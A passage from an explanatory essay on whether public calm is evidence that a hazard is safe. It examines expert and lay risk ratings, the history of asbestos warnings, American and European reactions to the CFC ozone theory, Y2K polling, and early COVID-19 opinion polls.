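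This is a good defence of the public's fears, but it makes public calm harder to use as evidence about deaths. If people fear some hazards for reasons other than the death toll, they can also be calm about deadly ones for such reasons. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants gave smoking one of the highest risk scores, 56, yet on average considered its current level of risk acceptable. They gave motor vehicles a slightly lower score, 50, but wanted them to be five to eight times safer. In 1978, the riskier people thought something was, the more they wanted its risk reduced. By 2013 that correlation was too weak to distinguish from chance. A pollster who asked only whether smoking needed more regulation could therefore mistake people who think it very dangerous for people who think it safe.

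The experts' ratings also have problems. The original 15 experts included a geographer, an economist and a lawyer, and many of the hazards they rated were outside their fields. Their ratings may have followed annual deaths so closely because they took "risk" to mean annual deaths, so the match may reflect how they understood the question as well as what they knew. For nuclear power, even the official figures were disputed. The estimate of 3,300 deaths left out later cancers, and in 1978 a review for the US nuclear regulator found that the Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results.

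Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared how experts and the public judge risk. They found little evidence that experts' judgements are different or more accurate. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts and laypeople also differed in social and demographic characteristics that are related to how people judge risk, so expertise may not have caused the differences in judgement. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, identified only one earlier study that had checked the accuracy of both groups' judgements of the size of risks. In it, 15 experts estimated numbers of deaths more accurately than laypeople, but the experts were a mixed group and the laypeople were a convenience sample.

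Experts can also disagree with one another for reasons unrelated to the evidence. *Perceived risk* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1981) discusses biases in the judgements of experts as well as laypeople. A later survey of American toxicologists found that views of chemical risks differed between those in industry, universities and government.

The evidence that experts judge risks more accurately than the public is weak, but that does not show that experts are no better. These studies mostly asked people to compare many hazards in general terms. A toxicologist may be no better than a shopkeeper at ranking skiing against handguns and still know far more about a solvent after testing it on animals. When experts are worried about a single technical risk and the public is calm, it is more useful to ask who has measured that hazard than how well experts in general have ranked 30 others.

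## Asbestos and the ozone layer

Asbestos disease and ozone loss both develop slowly and are hard to see, so public calm about them should be especially weak evidence of safety. In Britain, asbestos became a big news story only in the 1960s, more than sixty years after a government inspector first described what the dust did to workers. But Americans' use of the gases in aerosol sprays fell within about a year of the first paper linking those gases to ozone loss.

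### Warnings from the factories

Asbestos is a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral that can be woven into cloth. Commercial mining began in Canada in the late 1870s, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 asbestos products. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect British factories, reported that breathing asbestos dust injured workers and that under a microscope the particles were sharp and jagged, like glass. *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's history of the warnings, says her remarks appeared in the Chief Inspector of Factories' annual report, which circulated widely among politicians and officials.

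A year later, the London doctor Montague Murray saw a 33-year-old man with diseased lungs who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The patient said he was the only survivor of the ten people working in the factory's carding room when he started, and that the others had all died at about thirty. If each of those nine had a one in five chance of dying from some other cause in that time, which is probably too high, the chance that all nine would die was about one in two million. This doesn't prove that asbestos killed them, because the patient may have been mistaken, or tuberculosis may have spread through the room. Officials could have checked his story against factory and death records, but nobody did.

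Murray described the case to a government inquiry into industrial diseases in 1906 and added that factories were now said to take considerable trouble over the dust. The inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of disease. That year, a French factory inspector reported deaths among asbestos textile workers and described equipment for catching the dust. Gee and Greenberg put the number of deaths at about 50. *Hazards of unsettling the dust*, Greenberg's 2001 book review in Times Higher Education, gives 16 in one factory's first five years.

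By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers because they assumed that conditions in the industry were harmful. An outsider would have learned more about the danger from these refusals than from the calm of people living near an asbestos factory.

Nellie Kershaw's case changed medical opinion in Britain. She worked in the spinning room of Turner Brothers Asbestos in Rochdale. Her doctor diagnosed asbestos poisoning in 1922 and said he saw 10 to 12 such cases a year. After she died in 1924, the pathologist William Cooke told the inquest that asbestos had scarred her lungs, and published the case in the *British Medical Journal*. More cases followed, and in 1928 the Factory Inspectorate began a survey of 363 asbestos workers. About a quarter had *asbestosis*, a scarring of the lungs. No one with less than four years in the industry had it, but 66% of workers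 with 20 years or more did. These figures were probably too low, because the survey left out anyone who had already quit through ill health.

In 1931 the government issued the world's first regulations to control asbestos dust. They required ventilation for the dustiest factory processes but did not protect most people who used asbestos products, such as workers who lagged pipes. The authorities brought only two prosecutions under the regulations between 1931 and 1968. Up to this point the evidence was in medical journals and official reports, which few members of the public would have read.

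### The cancer findings

Doctors in the United States, Germany and Britain began reporting lung cancer in asbestos workers in the 1930s. Germany accepted the link early and began compensating workers with the disease in 1943.

That same year Leroy Gardner, a pathologist at the Saranac Laboratories in the United States, told the companies sponsoring his research that mice exposed to asbestos had developed an excess of lung tumours. They forbade publication. Turner & Newall, the British group that owned the Rochdale factory, sent the report to its head of research, who thought the link quite plausible because he knew of several cases among the company's employees. Gardner's successor repeated the experiment, got similar results and lost the job, as Greenberg recounts in Times Higher Education. Anyone reassured by the lack of published animal evidence was therefore relying on laboratories whose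 sponsors could suppress bad results.

Turner Brothers had also looked for cancer among its workers in three internal studies and found none, but its company doctor admitted to knowing no statistics. In 1953 the company asked an outside epidemiologist, Richard Doll, to investigate. Doll found that men with 20 years or more of exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in 1955.

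Researchers then found that asbestos could kill people who had never worked with it, by causing mesothelioma, a normally very rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. In 1960, doctors in South Africa published 47 cases from around the asbestos mines and traced all but two to earlier contact with asbestos. Some of the patients had played on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease.

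Two studies presented in New York in 1964 persuaded most experts that asbestos caused the disease. In the United States, Irving Selikoff could not get a manufacturer's records, so he used a trade union's. Of 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years of exposure, 339 had asbestosis, and the group had seven times the normal rate of lung cancer. In London, Muriel Newhouse studied 76 mesothelioma patients from one hospital's records. More than half had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, and a third of the others had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

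### What ended the calm

From 1964, newspapers and broadcasters in Britain and the United States kept asbestos on the political agenda. British television programmes in 1971 and 1975 exposed conditions at the Acre Mill asbestos plant in Yorkshire. The local member of parliament complained that inspectors had not enforced the 1931 rules there, and an official investigation upheld the complaint. The government set up a committee, which recommended tighter controls in 1979.

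The government put these recommendations into effect only after July 1982, when Yorkshire Television showed a two-hour documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman who was dying of mesothelioma after working at Acre Mill for a few months. Doll criticised the film as emotional and unscientific. It added little to what specialists knew, since they had accepted the link between asbestos and mesothelioma 18 years earlier. The public became more alarmed in 1982 because of the film, so the timing of that alarm gave almost no information about the risk, and the calm of 1981 hadn't given much either.

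Import figures show roughly when demand for asbestos fell. European Union countries imported more than 800,000 tonnes in 1980 and only 100,000 tonnes in 1993. Regulation and cheaper substitutes contributed to the fall, so it doesn't measure fear alone. France banned asbestos in 1997 and Britain in 1999. In the United States, a court overturned most of a 1989 ban in 1991. The Environmental Protection Agency didn't ban chrysotile, the last type still in use there, until 2024, and it gave some plants long phase-out periods.

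People are still dying from asbestos they were exposed to while the public was calm. A 1999 estimate put the toll in the European Union at 250,000 to 400,000 deaths over the following 35 years. In Britain, asbestos cancers were killing about 3,000 people a year in the mid-1990s, and by the early 2020s the official estimate for all asbestos diseases was about 5,000 a year. A Dutch study calculated that a ban in 1965, soon after experts had accepted the mesothelioma findings, would have spared 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected in the Netherlands by 2030.

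### Why it took so long

Lung cancer from asbestos usually appears 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathes the dust, and mesothelioma after about 40. Factories were becoming less dusty over time, so the people falling ill at any given date had worked in dustier conditions, and the industry could say that the new conditions were safe. Nobody could refute this for another 20 to 40 years, by which time the factories had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this problem the *latency lacuna*. Murray's remark of 1906 was an early version of the industry's argument. In 1964, researchers studying the Rochdale factory were still suggesting that its special dangers might have been completely eliminated.

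Healthy survivors also reassured people. When David Gee visited asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed to the healthy pensioners who came back each year for a party. Suppose a factory had hired 100 people. The pensioners at its party would look equally healthy whether asbestos had killed 5 or 40 of those workers before retirement, because only survivors could come. Deane had described this mistake in 1898, noting that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive on it.

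Few people knew a victim in the early decades. The 1921 census counted 3,762 workers in the asbestos industry in England and Wales, or about one person in 10,000. Those who fell ill tended to leave, so inspectors lost sight of them, and doctors easily mistook asbestosis for tuberculosis. Later, as smoking spread, a family that lost a smoker to lung cancer would naturally blame the cigarettes, but asbestos might have contributed too. One American study found that asbestos alone raised the risk of lung cancer fivefold, smoking alone tenfold, and the two together more than fiftyfold.

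By the middle of the twentieth century, far more people were handling asbestos on building sites and in shipyards than in asbestos factories, but researchers kept studying the factories. The cancer researcher Julian Peto later called this a "stupid mistake".

Asbestos was also useful because it prevented fires and made brakes safer. In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* argued that it could save more lives than it was likely to endanger. This was social attenuation of a real danger, and some of it took place among doctors, so someone who asked a well-read doctor about asbestos that year might have come away calmer.

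### Were the early warnings clear at the time?

Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late*, argues that the list of warnings going back to 1898 makes the public's calm look like neglect only in hindsight, because historians have picked a few sentences out of thousands of pages about other dangers. In 1899 the inspectors discussed asbestos in less than six lines of a 536-page report. A standard work of 1902 on dangerous trades mentioned it once in 891 pages. Its editor's next book had more than 100 pages on dusty occupations and nothing about asbestos. As late as 1929, a chest specialist could not find asbestos in the standard works on lung disease.

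Bartrip also denies that officials were slow once they had good evidence. They began their inquiry within four years of Cooke's first paper and had regulations three years after that. Thomas Legge, the medical adviser to Britain's trade unions, praised their speed. Manufacturers and unions accepted the rules, and all sides seem to have believed that better ventilation would solve the problem.

Tweedale's *Magic mineral to killer dust* (2001), a history based on Turner & Newall's archive, takes nearly the opposite view, that asbestos was already known to be lethal at the start of the twentieth century. That is too strong if it means that doctors in general knew. The record from 1898 to 1906 shows that a few inspectors and at least one doctor had seen people fall ill and suspected the dust.

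But officials who didn't know the answer could still have been at fault, because they had good reason to look for it. Gee and Greenberg point out that nobody followed up the deaths of the nine workers Murray's patient described, or surveyed the people still working in that factory. Deane had written that only comparative death statistics could settle such questions and that inspectors didn't have time to collect them, but the government could have paid somebody to do it. Legge had examined the dust under the microscope in 1898, and in a book published in 1934 he wrote that "opportunities for discovery and prevention" had been "badly missed". Bartrip replies that anyone looking back on a long career might say the same.

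Bartrip argues persuasively that most experts before the 1920s were not hiding anything, but their honesty hardly helps us interpret their calm. They were calm because nobody had counted the deaths, and they would have been just as calm whether asbestos dust was killing one worker in a hundred or one in three.

The hindsight objection has less force after 1931. Bartrip argues that the regulations worked, because inspectors recorded 18 asbestosis deaths in 1957, only twice as many as in 1931, while asbestos imports had grown more than sevenfold. Yet most of those who died in 1957 had probably breathed the dust decades earlier, when Britain imported much less asbestos, so comparing their deaths with 1957 imports is a poor measure of the danger to people working then. Doll did conclude in 1955 that the factories had become safer. But the figure of 18 left out cancers, which turned out to account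 for most of the deaths. The hindsight objection also doesn't apply to the mouse tumours, because Gardner's sponsors knew about them at the time.

Bartrip does identify a real problem with learning from asbestos alone. Inspectors also wrote a few lines about many other substances, and some of those warnings may have proved unfounded. To know how seriously a reader in 1899 should have taken six lines about asbestos, we would have to look at many such hazards and count how often the warnings were right.

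### Americans and their spray cans

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used to cool refrigerators and push the contents out of spray cans. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them safe to use at home. But Molina and Rowland found that ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere splits CFCs and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone in a chain reaction. One estimate at the time was that each chlorine molecule destroyed about 10,000 ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so less ozone would mean more cancer.

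They had worked this out from laboratory experiments and computer projections, so they did not have to wait for people to fall ill, as the doctors studying asbestos did.

The news spread quickly and reached an American television comedy, in which a character called his wife's hair spray a killer. In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned for an immediate ban on CFC sprays. Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) reports that the group cited a Harvard prediction that the ozone layer would shrink by 10% within 15 years.

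American CFC use and aerosol emissions fell before the federal ban. World use of CFCs had been growing by about 10% a year, but between 1974 and 1975 it fell by about 15%. *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, an article published in Resources at the time, attributes this to bad publicity. The whole decrease took place in the United States, which accounted for about half of world use, so American use must have fallen by between a quarter and a third in one year. Emissions from American aerosols fell 41%, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978).

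Shoppers were not responsible for the whole fall. In June 1975, Oregon became the first state to ban CFC sprays, and the household-products company SC Johnson removed CFCs from its production lines. An industry executive had urged the company to wait for a longer study instead of acting on "emotion". Other manufacturers switched propellants too, and a customer who bought the same deodorant as before might not have noticed. The companies may have been responding to the science, to worried customers or to the prospect of a ban. The recession of 1974–75 probably explains little, since it also affected Europe and Japan, yet use outside the United States did not fall.

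These figures measure precautions, which are only a rough guide to worry. Pump sprays and roll-on deodorants were already in the shops, so someone could easily give up spray cans after reading one article, without being very frightened. People who did not know that asbestos was in their walls could not make a similar choice.

Federal regulators moved more slowly than the market. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) turned down the petition in July 1975 by three votes to two. A federal task force had put off the decision until the National Academy of Sciences could report, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline of the dispute. In 1977, CPSC and two other agencies announced a joint phase-out, with warning labels to encourage consumers to cut back in the meantime. They issued the final order in March 1978, and the ban on most CFC aerosols began to take effect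 that October.

### Was the alarm justified by the evidence?

The academy's report of September 1976 broadly confirmed the theory but was much less urgent than the headlines. The academy estimated that if CFC use stayed at the 1973 level, the world would eventually lose about 7% of its ozone (range 2% to 20%). The loss would start at about 0.1% a year and reach 3.5% after 50 years. The prediction in the petition had been 10% within 15 years. The academy thought that waiting two more years for better measurements would do little harm, causing perhaps fewer than five extra deaths a year, more than a century later.

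Nobody had observed any loss of ozone by 1976, but this was not evidence against the theory, though opponents of a ban could point to it. The predicted loss by then was only about 0.5%, while natural variation could move ozone levels up or down by 5%, so the measurements would have looked much the same whether or not the theory was true. At 0.1% a year, the loss would have taken another 45 years to grow as large as those swings, although careful averaging could have revealed a trend sooner.

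Public alarm can be evidence that a danger exists without showing that it is urgent. An American who stopped buying hair spray in 1975 was right about the chemistry but had probably heard exaggerated claims about how fast the damage would come. The academy's scientists agreed that the hazard was real and were calm about a two-year delay.

### The calmer publics of Europe

Molina and Rowland's paper was available everywhere, and the ozone layer protects Europeans as much as Americans. Yet CFC use outside the United States did not fall in 1975, and *Resources* reported late in 1976 that most European governments and Japan were more cautious than the United States about regulating the gases. But some Scandinavian countries also banned most CFC aerosols in the late 1970s, according to Western Oregon University's *International Agreements on CFC Usage*.

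The evidence about ordinary Europeans is indirect. A steady sales total for the rest of the world could hide a fall in Sweden and a rise in Italy, and sales can't show whether people had heard of the theory. A shopper in Milan who had followed the argument and was calmly waiting for measurements would have bought the same can of hair spray as one who had never heard of CFCs.

Even so, the contrast is useful because the hazard was practically the same for both publics. The difference in reaction must therefore have come from something else, such as press coverage, campaigning groups or the attitudes of governments and manufacturers. Someone who judged the danger only by shopping habits would have raised their estimate after looking at Americans and lowered it after looking at Europeans. They could have done better by reading the academy's report, after which they would have learned little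 more from either public's behaviour.

The American reaction to CFCs was an exception to the pattern of calm about slow, invisible harms, as was the later alarm over ethylene dibromide in food. CFCs differed from asbestos in 1930 in several ways: nearly every household had an aerosol can, the feared result was cancer, scientists and campaigners could say so publicly, and no employer held the data.

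### The hole over Antarctica

In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third from earlier decades. This was far worse than the gradual global loss the academy had predicted. The academy had not accounted for the weather over the South Pole, where winds trap very cold air and clouds form high in the atmosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles enable chlorine to destroy ozone much faster. The 1974 warnings had been right about the cause but had not predicted that the damage would be greatest over Antarctica.

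After the finding, people everywhere could see the hole on a map, and cautious governments had less reason to wait. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, and every country has since ratified it. By November 2026, countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

Recovery is slow because the gases last for decades. The 2022 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The two organisations have prepared a new assessment, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Down To Earth's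 *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research warning that space debris and emissions of chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade.

Single years are a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 ozone hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). In 2026, an unusually strong ring of polar winds produced the seventh largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, though NOAA (2026) said the long-term recovery was still on track. People who judged the danger by the latest hole would have been relieved one year and alarmed the next, although the underlying danger hardly changed.

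There is good reason to be calm about the ozone layer today, but that calm is evidence about a hazard that people have already reduced, as with Mosul Dam after the repairs.

### Scoring the two cases

For both asbestos and the ozone layer, the scores below are rough judgements of how likely each of the four steps from detection to public reaction was at the time, if the hazard was serious. These judgements are easier to make now than they would have been then. As before, the estimate starts at 10%, and the likelihood ratio of calm is the probability that at least one step doesn't happen.

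| Step | Asbestos cancer, Britain, 1950 | Ozone loss, United States, 1975 | Ozone loss, most of Europe, 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Publish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Media carry | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Public reacts | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Alarm if serious | 2.5% | 66% | 12% |
| Estimate after calm | 9.8% | 3.7% | 8.9% |

Asbestos scores low on detection because cancer appeared only after a long delay, and low on publication because companies were withholding results. Its media score is the lowest because the findings that did get out went to medical journals and official reports. The public score is 0.5 because people responded once television showed them a victim. For ozone, the detection and publication scores are the same on both sides of the Atlantic. The European media and public scores are the least certain in the table, because almost the only evidence for them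 is that sales did not fall.

If Americans had stayed calm about CFCs after months of publicity, their calm would have been fairly good evidence that the theory was weak. British calm about asbestos in 1950 was almost no evidence about the risk either way, and a more responsive public alone would not have changed that. If people had reacted to every report that reached them, the chance of alarm would have risen only from 2.5% to 5%. In Europe in 1975, the same change would have raised it from 12% to about 40%.

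## Y2K and the first weeks of COVID-19

The evidence of public calm about asbestos and CFCs is mostly indirect, from news coverage and sales figures. Pollsters closely followed two faster hazards, the Y2K computer fault in 1998 and 1999 and COVID-19 in early 2020. In one poll on each, Americans were about equally calm. Gallup (1999) found that 29% were at least somewhat concerned about Y2K two weeks before the date change. Gallup (2020) found that in the first half of February 2020, 36% were at least somewhat worried that they or a family member would be exposed to the new coronavirus. The year 2000 brought only minor computer problems, but COVID-19 had killed more than 330,000 Americans by the end of 2020.

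### Two digits for the year

Many computer systems in use in the late 1990s dated from ten or twenty years earlier, when memory was scarce. To save space, their programmers stored only the last two digits of each year. A bank's program might work out the age of a loan from 1995 by subtracting 95 from the last two digits of the current year. This gave the correct answer of 4 in 1999, but in 2000 it would give −95, and any interest based on that figure would be wrong. An article in The Conversation describes other fears, such as monitoring software that would stop working because it seemed to have expired. One failure might also cause others in power grids, telephone networks and hospitals.

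The best repair was to rewrite the software to store all four digits of the year. Where there was too little memory for that, programmers could make the system treat 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050, and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999. Some equipment had the fault in its built-in chips (*embedded systems*), and its owners had to replace the hardware. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending at about $100 billion. The fault was easy to explain, but Y2K was still a technical risk because a customer at a cash machine could not see whether anyone had repaired its software.

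### Americans heard more and worried less

Gallup asked American adults about Y2K five times in the year before the date change.

| Poll | Had heard "a great deal" | Expected major problems | Very or somewhat concerned | Would stockpile food and water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | 39% | 34% | 56% | 26% |
| March 1999 | 56% | 21% | not asked | 39% |
| August 1999 | 64% | 11% | 36% | 36% |
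| November 1999 | 70% | 12% | not asked | 40% |
| December 1999 | 67% | 7% | 29% | 42% |

Lack of awareness can't explain why worry about Y2K fell, because the share of people who had heard little or nothing about the problem also fell, from 21% to 12%. People may have worried less because they understood the problem better, but Gallup asked only how much they had heard. Some may have heard a lot of news without learning why programmers had been alarmed.

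At the end of the year, more people said they would stockpile food and water than at the beginning, although far fewer expected major problems. Fewer planned more drastic precautions. The share who said they would withdraw a large amount of cash fell from 31% to 21%, and the share who said they would buy a generator or wood stove fell from 17% to 12%. Bottled water is cheap and people can drink it later, so buying some makes sense even for someone who thinks a disaster is very unlikely. Someone who measured only stockpiling would have wrongly concluded that fear was growing.

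The wording of the question changed the result even more. On 28 December, according to Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (2000), 37% of Americans thought major problems in the United States were likely. Less than two weeks earlier, only 7% had expected them. Public alarm had probably not surged in between. The earlier question made people choose between major problems, minor problems and none, so someone who put the chance of major problems at 30% would naturally have answered "minor". The later question asked how likely major problems were, and the same person could reasonably have said "somewhat likely". That answer accounted for 30 of the 37 percentage points.

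People also expressed more concern when asked about particular systems. In the mid-December poll, 34% thought banking or accounting systems were likely to fail and 27% thought air traffic control was. At least a fifth of Americans therefore seem to have thought air traffic control would probably fail but did not expect "major problems". A single percentage from any of these questions is a poor measure of how calm people were. The trend is more reliable, because Gallup repeated the same questions and nearly all the answers moved in the same direction.

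Most of these calm people still thought the warnings had been justified. In the poll of 28 December, 59% called them a necessary precaution and 38% called them an unnecessary overreaction.

### Why so little went wrong

Hundreds of computer problems occurred in January 2000. The Senate committee's examples include late Medicare payments, credit card companies that billed customers twice, trouble with a spy satellite system and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange. None caused serious disruption. Either the fault had never been very dangerous, or people had repaired it in time. The public predicted the outcome correctly either way, but was right about the fault itself only if it had never been very dangerous.

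The economist John Quiggin argues in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that the fault was mostly minor. He compares places that spent heavily on repairs with places that did not. Italy repaired only its critical systems, and its official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. Eastern European countries almost entirely ignored the problem. Many of the 23 million small businesses in the United States were not ready. The American and Australian governments were worried enough to plan to evacuate embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Yet nothing serious went wrong in any of these places.

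Quiggin also thinks the evidence was good enough before the date change. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting software had to handle the new date early. Gartner, a consultancy that had done much to publicise the problem, estimated that 35% of failures would happen during 1999. No critical system failed that year. Suppose ten critical failures were coming, each with a 35% chance of happening in 1999. The chance that none would happen that year is 0.65 to the power of ten, or about 1.3%. With only three failures coming, the chance is about 27%. The lack of critical failures in 1999 was therefore strong evidence that there wouldn't be many in 2000, but it couldn't rule out a few.

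A quiet 1999 was evidence mostly about accounting software. It was weaker evidence about lifts and power stations, because forecasters expected embedded chips to fail mainly at the moment of the date change. Engineers had to test the chips directly. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters predicted that 2% to 3% of them would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 lowered the predicted rate to 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

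Defenders of the repairs reply that the unprepared benefited from other people's work. The Conversation argues that patches sent worldwide by software companies protected those who had done nothing. The Senate Special Committee suggests further reasons why other countries escaped. Those countries may have done more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, using tools and experience from countries that had started earlier. Multinational companies had repaired their foreign sites. Many organisations had extra staff standing by or switched to manual operation, and some just turned their computers' clocks back.

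The committee also suspected that many failures went unreported. On an official international website, 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had described some there. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the committee, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems, according to Deseret News.

Quiggin answers that campaigners for repairs had insisted on checking huge numbers of individual devices. If that had been necessary, an Italian company could not have benefited from American checks on American devices. And if countries could start late and borrow the solutions, Australia could have done the same instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion. He also argues that Italy had plenty of computers, so a shortage of them does not explain why it was safe, and that countries with older systems should have had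 more trouble with two-digit dates.

The patch explanation works well for standard software, since a supplier can fix a program once and send the new version to every customer, but it works badly for programs that a company had written for its own use. Unreported failures can't explain the rest either, because a country could hide a faulty payroll but not a long power cut. Quiggin's comparison, though, can't show what would have happened to a large American bank that repaired nothing, because the big banks had repaired their systems.

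Programmers made this objection when Quiggin returned to the subject 25 years later in a blog post, *Y2K*. One had worked on software for medical laboratories in the late 1990s and had found date faults that would have affected companies serving millions of patients. Laboratories can't wait for repairs, because blood samples spoil and urgent tests pile up. Quiggin agreed that critical systems like these needed fixing in advance, but he objected to checking everything else, down to office microwave ovens. He would have fixed most software only after it failed.

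In surveys before the date change, more than 70% of companies said they had already had a Y2K failure, and the public had noticed almost none of them. So the fault was common, as the programmers say, and usually easy to fix, as Quiggin says. Neither the American nor the Australian government published a serious comparison of what the repairs cost and what they prevented, so nobody knows how many critical repairs averted a disaster.

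Italians were also right to be calm, but for worse reasons. The head of Italy's Y2K body estimated in 1999 that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was and only 20% thought it a serious problem. People who had never heard of the bug would have been just as calm if it had been about to shut down the country's power stations.

### Whether Americans were judging the fault or the officials

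American worry about Y2K fell as official reassurance grew. In a report released on 2 March 1999, the Senate committee predicted only "a bump in the road" at home and the most serious effects abroad, according to Internet Scout. In November, CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns* reported that President Clinton expected "no major national breakdowns" but still worried about developing countries and some small businesses. The same month, John Koskinen, who led the federal effort, told Congress that the country's power, telephone, financial and main transport systems would come through successfully (International Information Programs, *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, 1999).

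Before Y2K, the public had more confidence in large American organizations than in small businesses or foreign governments. In August 1999, Gallup (1999) found that 91% were confident that large American companies would upgrade their computers in time, and 81% that the federal government would. Only 65% were confident about small American businesses, 49% about the governments of other developed countries and 19% about those of less developed ones. Gallup thought that months of public information campaigns by government agencies, utilities and banks seemed to be working.

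Officials and the public both wrongly expected major Y2K problems in other countries. On 28 December 1999, 70% of Americans thought such problems were likely. This shared mistake is good evidence that the public had taken its view from officials, because someone who had worked out independently that the fault was minor would have been calm about Italy too.

The timing also suggests that technical evidence was not what calmed the public. The share of Americans expecting major problems had already fallen from 34% to 11% by August, before tests showed how rarely embedded chips would fail. The 2000 financial year had started uneventfully by then, but probably few people outside accounting departments had noticed.

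Still, the public did not accept everything it heard. In Gallup's August poll, 48% thought banking and accounting systems were likely to fail, a higher share than for any other system on the list. Gallup (1999) compared the poll with a September Senate report, which correctly predicted that American financial services would be ready.

Americans' calm was about as good as evidence about the Y2K risk as the official reassurance behind it. Officials had a motive to reassure people, since 16% of Americans said in December 1998 that they would take all their money out of the bank. But the same officials had publicised the fault and were still giving bad news about small businesses and foreign countries, which makes their good news about American power and telephones more credible. Anyone who had read their reports could have ignored the polls, because the public's calm added no further evidence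 about the risk.

Alarm inside companies was also an unreliable guide to the Y2K risk. Quiggin points out that a manager who advised fixing systems only after they failed risked blame and lawsuits if something broke, while a manager who spent too much on repairs risked almost nothing. If no disaster came, managers could credit the repairs. They therefore had reason to recommend large repair programmes whether or not they thought the fault was dangerous.

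Many Americans remember the public as more worried about Y2K than polls at the time showed. In a January 2024 YouGov survey of Americans aged 30 and over, 32% said they had been very or somewhat concerned about Y2K, but 72% remembered most other people being concerned. Gallup had found 56% concerned at the end of 1998 and 29% a year later. In the YouGov survey, 68% also called Y2K an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources, while 14% called it a serious problem that people had managed effectively. Y2K is a poor example of a public panic that proved groundless, because most people were not worried by the time the date arrived.

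### COVID-19, poll by poll

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the new coronavirus an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Over the next six weeks, Gallup twice asked Americans whether they worried that they or their families would be exposed. Ipsos' *Coronavirus Results Wave 3* (2020) and *Coronavirus Results Wave 4* (2020) report how many people in several countries thought the virus was a high or very high threat to them personally. The table shows these results alongside events at the time.

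| Poll dates in 2020 | Result | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 3–16 February | Worried about exposure: US 36% | The US has 15 confirmed cases |
| 14–15 February | High personal threat: US 12%, UK 9%, Italy 17% | American modellers begin weekly forecasts on 18 February |
| 28–29 February | High personal threat: US 18%, UK 12%, Italy 16% | US stocks fall on 24 February; the first reported US deaths come on 29 February |
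| 2–13 March | Worried about exposure: US 60% | The WHO declares a pandemic on 11 March; the US declares a national emergency on 13 March |
| 12–14 March | High personal threat: US 22%, UK 19%, Italy 48% | The UK orders a lockdown on 23 March |

Concern rose steeply in other American polls. KFF's *The Public's Awareness Of and Concerns About Coronavirus* found that 43% were concerned in mid-February that they or someone in their family would get sick. By mid-March the figure was 62%, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Santhanam (2020) reports that the share of people concerned about the virus spreading in their own communities rose from 44% in early February to 70% in mid-March.

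As with Y2K, the level of concern that polls found depended heavily on the wording of the question. GQR's *An analysis of global public opinion on COVID-19* notes that 60% of Americans in the Gallup poll that ended on 13 March were worried about exposure, while only 22% in an Ipsos poll of almost the same date saw a high personal threat. The two results are compatible, since a healthy 25-year-old could expect to be exposed to the virus but not expect much harm from it.

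In February, most people who were calm about the virus had heard of it. An Ipsos survey of eight countries, described by the World Economic Forum (2020), found that 86% of respondents had seen, read or heard a great deal or a fair amount about it. But someone could know that there was an outbreak in China without knowing how quickly it could grow at home. Even specialists couldn't say what share of infected people would die. They could count deaths among confirmed patients, but they didn't know how many infections the tests had missed.

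Government officials gave the public little reason to worry. Malay Mail (2020) reported that President Trump at first played down the risk. Gallup's February poll found that 77% of Americans were confident in the federal government's ability to handle an outbreak, a higher share than for Zika, Ebola, swine flu or bird flu.

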